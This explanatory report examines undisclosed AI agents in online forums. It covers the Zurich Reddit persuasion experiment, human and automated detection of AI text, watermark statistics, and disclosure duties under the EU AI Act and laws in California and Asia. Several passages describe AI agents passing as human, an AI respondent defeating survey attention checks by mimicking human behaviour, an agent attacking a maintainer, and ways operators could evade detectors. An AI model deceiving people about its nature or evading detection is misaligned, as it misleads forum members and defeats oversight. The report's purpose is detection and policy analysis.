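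The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the community in April. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first stood by its approval of the study. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers apologised, stopped using the data and agreed not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

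The draft says that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments, but some may have noticed without saying so. In Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, Logan MacGregor says he recognised one of the accounts as a bot when he was an ordinary member. He suspected a foreign propaganda campaign but didn't report it, and soon afterwards he became a moderator. He doubts that the moderators could have found the accounts, because the community gets tens of thousands of comments a day.

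Reddit's software seems to have done better. The researchers said that its automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of their 34 accounts, which means Reddit hid the accounts' posts from others without telling the account holder. This figure comes from a 404 Media article that Administrata reposted. In their own announcement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the moderators gave neither number, but they listed 13 accounts that were still active and said Reddit had already removed others, which fits 21 out of 34. MacGregor remembered the total as "31-ish". Reddit's chief legal officer said only that the company had detected "many" of the accounts, according to BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment*.

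If the researchers' figure is right, the filters caught 62% of the accounts when readers had reported none. But Reddit hasn't said what triggered the filters or how many real people's accounts they caught over the same period. Reddit said it didn't know about the experiment until afterwards, so it probably removed the 21 accounts as ordinary spam, without realising they belonged to one operator who had 13 more.

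### How well people recognise AI

Readers on r/changemyview were no more gullible than most people. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of Reddit moderators, cites research showing that people can't reliably distinguish AI text from human text and rely on misleading clues. In March 2025, researchers announced that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed a Turing test, in which people try to tell a machine from a human through conversation. SOFX's *AI Bots Infiltrated Reddit in a Secret Social Manipulation Test* gives its success rate as 73%.

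Jones and Bergen, who ran that test, had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then decide which was human. Judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona, but only 36% of the time without one. An operator's instructions can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine. Forum members usually have no such warning and no human beside the agent for comparison, although they can read an account's older posts.

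Practice with language models seems to make people much better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people who often use language models for writing to judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five such readers misclassified only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been rewritten to hide their origin. Moderators who read AI text every day might do nearly as well on long posts. But a two-line reply contains much less evidence, and five experienced readers can't examine every comment on a busy forum.

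### Detectors that read the text

AI-text detectors have improved since July 2023, when OpenAI withdrew its own because it was too inaccurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an open one on many kinds of human and AI passages. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on either human or AI text. It still did well on passages of 50 words or fewer and on AI text that had been run through a tool to disguise it. The claim that AI text is impossible to detect is therefore out of date, though each new model could change the results.

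Theory doesn't rule out detection either. Yang and Menczer cite one paper arguing that detection may become impossible if AI text is indistinguishable from human text. Another shows that detection remains possible as long as any difference exists, but that detectors need more text as the difference shrinks. An account with 200 posts therefore gives a detector a much better chance than an account with two, if the detector is already fairly accurate on each post.

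Second-language writers are at greater risk of being wrongly flagged. Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors on English exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written, but few essays by American schoolchildren. Newer detectors may be fairer. A forum can check by running a detector on its members' posts from before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, since almost every flag on those would be a mistake. It should check the results for second-language writers separately.

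A detector can also correctly flag AI-edited text when the account belongs to a person, as with the Polish boiler owner's reply. If many honest members use AI to edit their posts, even a perfect text detector will flag mostly people. This matters for forums that screen posts with such tools, as the EA Forum does.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known version in 2023.

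1. Before the model chooses each word, the software uses the previous word and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list.
2. The software makes green words slightly more likely, which readers don't notice.
3. A detector with the key counts the green words. If the lists are the same size, about half the words in ordinary text will be green.

The detector then works out how unlikely the count would be in text without a watermark. For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, it calculates *z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4), which is the number of standard deviations by which *G* exceeds the *T*/2 expected by chance.

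Suppose the watermark makes 72% of words green. A 25-word reply would have 18 green words (*z* = 2.2), and ordinary text of that length would have at least that many about 2% of the time. A 200-word post would have 144 (*z* = 6.2), and ordinary text of that length would have at least that many less than one time in a million. So a forum could rely on a watermark in a long post but not in a typical short reply.

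The main advantage of watermarks over other text detection is that the provider can set the false positive rate in advance, and that rate should be about the same for second-language writers as for anyone else. But watermarking needs the provider's cooperation. Yang and Menczer note that people can remove watermarks from open models and that paraphrasing makes watermarks much harder to detect, so text without one may still be AI-generated. Nor does a watermark prove that an agent runs the account, since the boiler owner's translation would have one too. Watermarks will mainly identify text from operators who aren't trying to hide, which may still be useful if the EU AI Act's marking duty makes watermarks common.

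### Signals that don't depend on the text

Evidence from surveys suggests that a question in a forum's sign-up form won't keep AI agents out. Survey researchers have long used attention checks, which are questions meant to screen out careless or automated respondents. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to the education of the person it was pretending to be. Westwood built this agent for the study, so the result doesn't measure how many real respondents are AI.

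Platforms can also look at how an account uses the site, including how quickly it fills in text boxes, how the mouse moves, the browser's technical details and which network the requests come from. An agent that writes perfect prose may still load pages and submit forms in ways that people rarely do.

These signals show whether software is operating the browser but not who wrote the words, so a person who pastes in an agent's draft will look human. People who use dictation or other assistive software may look automated. Volunteer moderators can't collect the data, and members may object to a platform that records every mouse movement. Agents can also imitate the signals, as Westwood's respondent did by copying human reading times, mouse movements and typing.

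There is little public evidence on how well these methods work against agents in forums. The most relevant figure is that Reddit caught 21 of 34 accounts, but it may have used other methods.

### Which signals last longest

A signal lasts if hiding it costs the operator a lot, or makes the agent less useful.

| Signal | What hiding it costs the operator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental admissions | Almost nothing | Disappears once the operator notices |
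| Style of writing | A little extra computing for each post | Also flags people who write with AI help |
| Watermark | A different model, or rewriting each post | Many models have none |
| Typing, timing and browser | Engineering work and slower posting | Misses people who post an agent's drafts |
| Real relationships with other members | Months of convincing activity for each account | New human members have none either |
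| Links between accounts | Separate resources for each account, or fewer accounts | Doesn't reveal a lone agent |

The wording of posts is the easiest thing to change. Orenstein and Birman say that Twitter operators can easily rewrite text, but that profile data is harder to fake and connections take a lot of effort to build. Profile data isn't always reliable, though. Most accounts in the fox8 botnet were more than seven years old, so a forum that trusts old accounts could still let in a botnet. A history of conversations with established members is harder to acquire, because it depends on what other people do.

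Links between accounts probably stay detectable longest as agents adapt, because they come from the operator's purpose. Someone who wants fifty accounts to make a product look popular can vary the wording and spread the comments over several weeks, but all fifty still have to praise the product. Keeping their devices, networks and histories separate also costs more with every account, which reduces the advantage of using cheap software. In 2023, Ferrara recommended looking for such signs of coordination across platforms.

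These links don't help detect a lone account, such as the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. A forum might still recognise such an agent from its writing or its browser. But its operator can easily change the writing style, and can avoid browser detection by pasting in each post by hand, since the platform's records would then show a real person using the site.

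## What does the EU AI Act require of agents in forums?

A lone agent is hard to detect if its operator wants it to pass as human. The EU's AI Act makes the people who build and use AI systems responsible for disclosing them. Under Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, most agents that converse with people must reveal that they are AI. But this duty falls on whoever built the agent, and it is unclear who that is when somebody assembles one at home from parts that others made.

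Article 50 contains four main duties. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the current wording.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
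| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | 2 August 2026 |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Label deep fakes, and some text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 |

The third duty matters little in forums where people only type. For all four duties, Article 50(5) requires clear information no later than when a person first interacts with the system or sees the content.

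The legal definitions are in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Either can be an individual or an organisation. (The Act also has a term "operator", which covers providers, deployers, importers and others, and is much broader than the person who runs an agent.)

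On 20 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved guidance on interpreting these requirements, the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), C(2026) 5054. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators will probably follow them. On several points that matter to forums, the guidelines go further than the Act's wording, and a company that disagrees could challenge those points in court.

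### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The European Commission includes coding agents and bots on social networks if they can hold a two-way exchange with people. The exchange can be a single message and reply, and the agent can start it.

A script that pastes the same boiler reply under every thread is probably not an AI system, since the Commission excludes simple rule-based replies. The disclosure requirement clearly covers an autonomous agent, but not a boiler owner who uses AI to translate their own notes, because a person is talking to the forum rather than the system.

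The duty to disclose is harder to apply when a human approves an agent's posts. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the possibility of human review doesn't remove the duty, but there is no duty if humans have "properly reviewed and sent" the output as the main participants in the conversation. The guidelines don't define a proper review for this purpose, though an operator who approves two hundred drafts an hour would struggle to meet any reasonable definition. The Zurich researchers reviewed their models' comments, but it is doubtful that they were the main participants in those conversations.

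Article 50(1) of the Act requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The most important addition in the European Commission's guidelines is that agents must also disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", because people need to know who delegated the task and who is accountable for the result.

The Commission's examples are agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. In most of these cases, the other side clearly needs to know whom it is dealing with, but a forum comment rarely commits anyone to anything. Naming the operator in public could also endanger, for example, someone who runs an agent to report arrests in a police state. The guidelines leave open whether a pseudonym would be enough, or a contact address that only moderators can use. The Act provides a firm basis for requiring agents to disclose that they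 are AI, but the requirement to disclose whom they act for currently rests on the Commission's opinion.

Providers often can't predict where an agent will end up. If they can't tell whether it will meet people, the European Commission expects them to build disclosure into its architecture and instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined had no documented default disclosure, so many providers had changes to make.

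The Act has no separate rule about questions, but under the guidelines an agent must disclose itself when someone asks about its nature or when the conversation suggests that the person is probably confused about it. This goes further than the disclosure on demand that Gausen and colleagues propose. A patient who asks an agent "Did you have the operation too?" evidently thinks they are talking to a person, so under the guidelines the agent would have to correct them.

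One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, in the European Commission's view, but riskier situations are likely to need reminders. Health advice is one of its examples, so an agent in the thyroid forum should probably identify itself more than once. Some methods don't count as disclosure on their own:

- a notice in the terms and conditions or the documentation
- a watermark or other mark that people can't see
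- a vague word such as "assistant"
- a general statement that a website uses AI

A cryptographic signature that only the website receives would fail because, like an invisible watermark, forum users can't see it. The Commission still encourages agents to carry verifiable credentials in addition to a disclosure that users can see.

The Commission treats each person's first contact with the system as a new first interaction, so an agent that discloses that it is an AI on page one of a public thread hasn't informed a member who replies to it on page six. The simplest solution is a label on every post, which the platform can add beside the account name or the agent can write into the text. People who read a thread without replying have less protection, because Article 50(1) covers those who interact with the system, but the marking and labelling duties also cover those who only see its output.

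### When the AI is obvious

Under the Act, providers don't have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in that context. The European Commission would limit the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains. It adds that people who know that agents exist won't necessarily recognise one. Providers must consider everyone who might foreseeably meet the system, and can't use the exception if children, elderly people or others who would find it less obvious are among them.

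This leaves almost no room for the exception in a human forum, where members assume that a person is behind each account. One of the Commission's examples of obviousness is a code-review chatbot available only to professional developers, who don't expect a human. An agent that submits a change to a public software project is different, even if it runs on the same model as the chatbot, because the project's maintainer expects a human.

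Article 50(1) also exempts AI systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. The European Commission gives an AI undercover agent as an example, so an undisclosed agent in an EU forum isn't necessarily illegal. The authorising law has to specify the purposes and include safeguards.

### Marks in the text, and the case for marking votes

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output, whoever posts it, in a form that software can read, such as a watermark. People must also be able to find out that the text is artificial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed this duty by four months for systems already on the market before August 2026, so it has applied to them only since 2 December 2026.

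A forum could in principle check posts for these marks. The European Commission wants detection to rely on public standards so that anyone can build a detector, ideally one that runs on the user's own device. Until such standards exist, providers may offer their own detectors if these work with other providers' detectors. But moderators won't be able to identify an operator from a mark, because the Commission says that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that providers shouldn't process information about the creator for this purpose.

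The Act exempts standard editing from marking, along with changes that don't substantially alter what the user put in. Under the guidelines, the exemption covers spelling corrections, translations, and assistive technology that turns a disabled person's own input into speech or text. Summaries need a mark, and so do rewrites that change the style, structure and meaning. The boiler owner's post would need no mark if the model only translated it, but might need one if the model wrote an article from a few rough notes. Providers may still find it simpler to mark everything a model writes, including translations.

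Source code and the comments within it do not need a mark either. When a coding agent proposes a change to a project, the maintainer should learn from the agent's messages that it is an AI, but if someone copies the code elsewhere, nothing in it will show that an AI wrote it.

The European Commission also excludes actions that people don't directly perceive, such as web requests and browser actions. Before the guidelines appeared, GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50 of the EU AI Act* had argued for the opposite reading. GovAI, a research organisation, was concerned that people could mistake an agent's likes and shares for genuine human opinion. Its argument goes like this:

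1. Article 50 requires providers to label the outputs of AI systems.
2. An agent's actions are plausibly outputs.
3. Labelling them would serve the Article's purpose, because it would help people tell AI activity from human opinion.
4. Labelling them is feasible, because a web request can carry the label as metadata.
5. So Article 50 probably requires labels on web requests and browser actions.

GovAI also argues that these labels must be verifiable, because the Act requires marking to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable". Anyone checking a label should be able to confirm who created it and whether somebody has tampered with it.

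The Act's wording gives GovAI some support. Article 50(2) covers systems that generate "synthetic audio, image, video or text content", but it requires providers to mark "the outputs of the AI system". The Act's definition of an AI system lists decisions among its possible outputs, and upvoting a comment is a decision, so the duty could extend to upvotes. The Commission instead reads the four kinds of content as a complete list of what providers must mark. This is probably the more natural reading, because outputs must be detectable as "artificially generated or manipulated", which is an odd way to describe an upvote.

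GovAI's position is stronger as policy, because reliable labels on web requests would let a forum exclude agents' votes from its counts. The current guidelines don't require providers to supply such labels. Article 50(1) doesn't require them either, since an agent that only votes isn't conversing with anyone. GovAI accepts that labels would do little good if people ignored them, or if most online content came from AI.

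### Public-interest text and invented faces

Article 50(4) directly requires deployers, including professional operators, to label AI-generated text that they publish "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". The European Commission counts text as published if a fairly large and indefinite number of unrelated people can read it, so posts on most open forums count but posts in a small private group do not. The duty covers opinions as well as facts, on topics from politics and public health to consumer safety. A campaign group whose agent argues about vaccination on a public board would have to label the posts. An agent's post praising a kettle's design would not need a label under Article 50(4), but Article 50(1) would still apply if the agent can answer replies.

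Deployers don't need to label text that a person has reviewed or an editor has controlled, provided somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says the reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts, so a quick approval or a grammar check isn't enough. The Commission also expects the identity and contact details of whoever is responsible to be public, although the Act itself requires only that someone holds the responsibility. By the Commission's standard, an operator who wants to stay anonymous can't rely on this exception.

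Deep fakes are images, audio or video, so a text post can't be one, but an agent's profile picture can. Under the Act, a deep fake must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". The European Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. On that reading, a company that gives its agent a realistic AI-generated face has to label the picture. The fox8 accounts' stolen selfies would not need a label, because they were real photographs.

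### Who falls outside

Forums have few duties under Article 50. A platform that only hosts what others post is neither a provider nor a deployer, though the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content. A platform that runs its own agent has the same duties as any other provider or deployer.

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections and public debate. The marks that Article 50 requires could help them find AI-generated content. As one way to reduce these risks, the law suggests prominent labels on realistic fake images, audio and video, whatever technology produced them, but that measure doesn't mention text. The duty to assess and reduce risks doesn't apply to a small discussion board. So no EU rule described here requires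 an ordinary forum to find out which of its members are agents.

Private individuals are exempt from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's examples include people who make deep fakes and spread them on social media. The exemption ends if the activity brings regular economic benefit or is part of a trade or freelance work. It also doesn't cover providers, even if they are private individuals. Article 2(10), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, refers only to the "obligations of deployers".

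Under the guidelines, a company that hires an advertising agency isn't a deployer if it has no say in whether or how the agency uses AI. If the agency fills forums with agents that recommend the company's products, the Article 50 duties fall on the agency and on whoever provides the agents.

The research exclusion might cover experiments like the one in Zurich. The Act excludes AI systems that researchers develop and put into service solely for scientific research. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, researchers who study whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation don't have to reveal the AI. Research ethics and data protection law still apply. A separate exclusion, for testing a system before its release, doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission doesn't explain how the two exclusions interact when researchers run agents in a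 live forum whose members never agreed to take part.

Article 50 applies to AI systems even if they are open-source, but open-source components are exempt if they aren't AI systems in themselves. Much of the uncertainty about home-made agents comes from this distinction.

### A hobbyist's agent

Suppose a retired plumber in Lyon installs OpenClaw, connects it to a commercial language model over the internet, writes a character file and lets the agent answer questions on a home-repair board. The plumber earns nothing from it. Article 50(1) applies only if the agent has a provider, and there are three candidates.

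The model company is the easiest to find, but it may not be responsible. Article 50 applies to AI systems, and the European Commission accepts that it doesn't explicitly cover the general-purpose models inside them. The Commission only encourages model companies to add disclosure and marking features that people building on their models can use. The model company would be the provider if it sold a finished agent under its own name, but here it supplied only the model, which the plumber could replace with a competitor's.

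OpenClaw's developers supplied the program that runs the agent. If that program is only a component of an AI system, they have no duties under Article 50. It may be only a component, because the Act's definition of an AI system requires the ability to infer from input, and the program can't do that without a model. But it comes with tools, a scheduler and a standard prompt, so a regulator might see it as a system that lacks only one part. Even then, the developers would have duties only if they had placed it on the market, which under the Act means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". Free software can meet that condition, but a volunteer project might not.

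That leaves the plumber, who arguably developed an AI system by combining parts that weren't one before, and put it into service. A provider can be a private individual, and the European Commission's text of Article 3 defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use". If the plumber is a provider, the personal exemption doesn't help, because it covers only deployers.

This reading has two weak points. First, the plumber may not have "developed" anything by choosing a model and writing instructions in plain French. The guidelines say that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing one, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name. They don't say whether a character file is enough. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Act's specific rules on when deployers and others count as providers concern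 high-risk systems, which a home-repair agent isn't. Second, a provider acts under its "own name or trademark", and it is unclear whether an invented username qualifies. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the related question of how much control or involvement makes someone the provider of a system they have developed for them by others.

The plumber is still the best candidate for provider. If neither the model nor OpenClaw is a complete AI system, someone must have made the system that is now posting, and only the plumber put the parts together. But the guidelines include no worked example of such a case, and their examples of providers that build systems for their own use are all organisations.

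If the plumber is the provider, they must make sure the agent identifies itself as an AI. Under the guidelines, the agent should also disclose that it acts for the plumber. Its text needs a machine-readable mark. The plumber may rely on the model company's watermark, if there is one, but remains responsible for whether the mark complies. The plumber has no labelling duty under Article 50(4) unless the hobby becomes professional, for example if the plumber earns regular commission on the boiler parts the agent recommends.

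If the plumber isn't the provider, perhaps nobody owes the forum any disclosure. The Act has a similar gap if the plumber buys a finished agent and tells it to pose as human. The seller is then the provider and must design the agent to disclose itself, but Article 50(1) doesn't bind the person who uses it. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* confirms that the duty applies only to providers, though deployers may need to cooperate in practice. A court might decide that someone who overrides the disclosure has created a new system and become its provider. Otherwise, the Act would require more of a hobbyist who builds an honest agent than of one who buys an agent and tells it to pose as human.

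### Supervision, fines and the Code of Practice

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement of Article 50, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. It would therefore deal with a model company's own agent, while the French authorities would presumably deal with the plumber's. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach, including a forum's moderators, can complain.

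The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies, 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million. For small and medium-sized businesses the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000. The European Commission's summary gives no lower maximum for private individuals. However, fines must be proportionate, and authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional and whether the offender cooperated.

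Companies can reduce their legal risk by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Signatories commit to particular ways of marking and labelling content, including digitally signed metadata (Cuatrecasas, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the Code adequate. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to it, and may take that into account when setting a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and have to show that their own methods are good enough. However, signing isn't conclusive proof of compliance (Orrick, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

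The Code covers the duties to mark and label content, but not the duty in Article 50(1) to tell people they are talking to an AI. Providers of agents have only the guidelines to help them work out how to meet that duty. National regulators have begun to explain the duty, and Slovenia's AKOS, for example, has published advice for providers based on the guidelines.

Authorities have been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Their powers work best against companies. The AI Office can demand documents, order access to a system, inspect business premises and impose daily penalties on a provider that refuses to cooperate. To act against an anonymous hobbyist, a national authority would first have to find out who runs the agent. The forum may have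 only an email address and some login records, and the hobbyist may live outside the EU. The Act can apply to providers abroad if people in the EU use their system's output, but collecting a fine from them would be much harder.

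## What have disclosure laws outside the EU achieved?

California has required some bots to disclose themselves since July 2019, seven years before Article 50 applied, but there is almost no public record of the law being enforced. Most later laws in the United States and Asia cover businesses that deal with customers, so they usually don't apply to an unpaid agent that answers questions in a forum. China's labelling rules are the main exception.

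### What California's bot law forbids

Governor Jerry Brown signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), known as SB 1001, in September 2018. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Siri* (2018), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. Someone breaks it only if all of these are true:

1. They use a bot, meaning an automated online account where "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are not the result of a person.
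2. The bot communicates or interacts online with a person in California.
3. They intend to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
4. They do this in order to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication.
5. Their aim is to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election.

Users of a bot aren't liable if they disclose it clearly and conspicuously.

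Breaking the law requires deceiving people about content as well as about who is speaking. If a seller's agent poses as a customer and truthfully writes that a kettle boils a litre in two minutes, the seller has lied about who is speaking, but arguably not about the content. If the agent wrote "I've had mine for three years", the seller would have lied about both.

The law only covers bots that seek a sale or a vote, so it doesn't cover the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, or one that gives free medical advice. It probably doesn't cover mass comments to regulators either. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, describes bots that sent the Federal Communications Commission hundreds of thousands of comments on net neutrality, and treats this as a worrying case of manufactured consensus. But the bots weren't selling anything, and a public consultation isn't an election.

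The law probably covers a bot that deceptively sells products on a forum with 300 members, because its ban applies to bots "online", which includes any public-facing website. EFF describes the law as limited to platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors, and welcomed this as a protection for community-run forums, but the enacted text doesn't support that reading. The threshold is part of the definition of "online platform", a term that appears again only in a clause exempting platforms' service providers from any duty.

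### What the legislature took out

The bill was originally much stronger. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018), the March 2018 version covered any undisclosed bot used with intent to mislead people, whatever the purpose. Platforms with at least 50 million monthly US visitors would have had to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, and decide whether to label or remove the account. They would also have had to report regularly to the state's Attorney General.

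In April the bill's author agreed to add a presumption that anyone who used a bot without disclosing it intended to mislead. A prosecutor could then have used the missing label as evidence of intent, and the bot's user would have had to explain its absence. The final law does not include the presumption.

An amended draft from June, also published as the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), removes the reporting system and narrows the ban to sales and elections. EFF had pressed for both changes, partly to protect free speech and anonymity. It argued that a platform could meet the 72-hour deadline by deleting an account, so it would have little reason to check whether the account belonged to a person. People could also file false reports to silence their opponents. These were serious objections, given how often detectors flagged humans. But removing the reporting system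 deprived the state of a regular source of evidence about undisclosed bots, and the final law did not replace it.

### Seven years without a visible case

SB 1001 sets no penalty and doesn't name an enforcer. Lawyers have to rely on other laws, mainly California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. Under that law, the Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private individuals can sue only if they have lost money or property, which rules out a voter deceived by a bot but might allow a claim by someone who bought a useless product on a bot's advice.

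Stricke (2020), in *People v. Robots*, notes that most criticism of the law concerned its lack of an enforcement mechanism. He proposes enforcing it through the Unfair Competition Law or suits for fraudulent deceit, and expects commercial cases to have the best chance. Such cases would still be expensive. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses a California law on disclosing training data that relies on the same means of enforcement. It warns that public enforcement would take a lot of resources and that the state government has little expertise in AI.

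Two California legislative committees reviewed SB 1001 in 2025 while considering a bill to strengthen it. Neither the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) nor the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025) mentions a lawsuit, fine or settlement under the law. Prosecutors may still have enforced it by sending warnings or settling disputes privately. The lack of reported cases also doesn't show whether companies complied, because a company that added a label in 2019 to stay out of trouble would have left no court record.

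The bill the committees were considering, AB 410, would have removed both the intent test and the limit to sales and elections. Anyone who used a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to make sure that it did three things:

- disclosed that it was a bot when it first communicated with a person
- answered truthfully if someone asked whether it was a bot or a human
- didn't try to mislead people about its identity

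Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The duty would have covered the agent in the thyroid forum, even though its operator sells nothing.

AB 410 had gaps too. It would have covered only bots that a reasonable person could mistake for a human and whose output came almost entirely from generative AI, so a script that pasted the same advertisement everywhere would no longer have counted as a bot. The Assembly committee also said the bill would exempt bots with "some form of human oversight". An operator who clicked "post" on an agent's drafts could have tried to claim that exemption.

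The Assembly passed the bill 77 to 2, and Microsoft supported it. But the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bots* (2025) warned that the new penalty could bring more lawsuits and significant court costs. The committee held the bill on 29 August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). The trade group CCIA reported that the bill would carry over to the 2026 session, but its official status had not changed by July 2026.

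### Later laws in the US and Asia

Later laws differ most in what triggers the duty to disclose. The last column of this table concerns an unpaid agent run by a private individual with nothing to sell.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who owes it | Who enforces it | Penalty | Does it reach an unpaid forum agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California bot law, 2019 | Deception aimed at a sale or a vote | Whoever uses the bot | Prosecutors; people who lost money | Up to $2,500 per violation | Only if it promotes a purchase or seeks votes |
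| US fake review rule, 2024 | A fake review or testimonial | Businesses | Federal Trade Commission | Up to about $53,000 per violation | No |
| Utah, 2025 version | A clear question from a consumer, or high-risk professional advice | Suppliers and licensed professionals | Division of Consumer Protection | Up to $2,500 per violation | No |
| Maine, 2025 | A consumer could mistake the chatbot for a human | Whoever uses it in trade | Mainly the Attorney General | Up to $10,000 if intentional | No |
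| China, September 2025 | AI-generated content | AI services, platforms and people who post | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | Set by other laws | Yes, through its posts |
| California companion-chatbot law, 2026 | A reasonable person would think the chatbot was human | Companies and others who offer companion chatbots | Users who suffer harm | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher | Almost certainly not |
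| South Korea, January 2026 | A product or service uses generative AI | AI businesses | Ministry of Science and ICT | Up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | No |

Utah and Maine require disclosure under opposite conditions. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires an ordinary supplier to disclose its use of AI only if the consumer makes a "clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI. Asking "Did you have the operation too?" would not be enough. Licensed professionals must disclose without being asked when they use AI for high-risk interactions, such as giving medical advice. A supplier that discloses at the start and throughout the conversation is safe from enforcement. Companies also cannot defend themselves against consumer protection claims by arguing that the AI made the statement.

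The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires a business to give clear notice whenever its chatbot might mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human, even if the consumer doesn't ask. It also covers "any other computer technology", so it could apply to a scripted bot. The law is limited to trade and commerce, which Maine's courts treat as activity in a business context, so it leaves out a hobbyist's agent that only gives advice.

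California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, uses a test similar to Maine's but applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It requires extra reminders for users the company knows are children. The law would probably cover a forum agent only if its operator offered a companion-chatbot platform, even if the agent consoled the same member every night. Unlike SB 1001, SB 243 lets people who suffer an injury sue for a fixed minimum sum, so they don't have to put an exact price on the harm.

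The federal rule on fake reviews forbids a business from creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists or has used the product. In a forum, a seller can't make a claim like "Mine did that last winter" honest just by labelling the account as a bot. The rule also forbids selling followers or views that the seller knows, or should know, are fake, if buyers can use them to misrepresent their influence for a commercial purpose. But it doesn't forbid a volunteer's agent from falsely claiming to own a boiler to make its free advice more convincing.

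South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses to tell users in advance when a product or service uses generative AI, and to label what the AI generates. People who encounter a company's agent in a forum may not count as users of its service, so even a commercial agent could be exempt from the advance notice requirement. The government has also promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year, which ends in January 2027, so a lack of fines in that period is not evidence of how well companies comply.

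China's measures cover much more of what is posted in forums because they apply to AI-generated content whether or not anyone is selling something. AI services must add visible labels to many kinds of output and hidden labels to files' metadata. People who post AI-generated content must declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. Platforms check for labels and mark content as generated, possibly generated or suspected of being generated, depending on the evidence.

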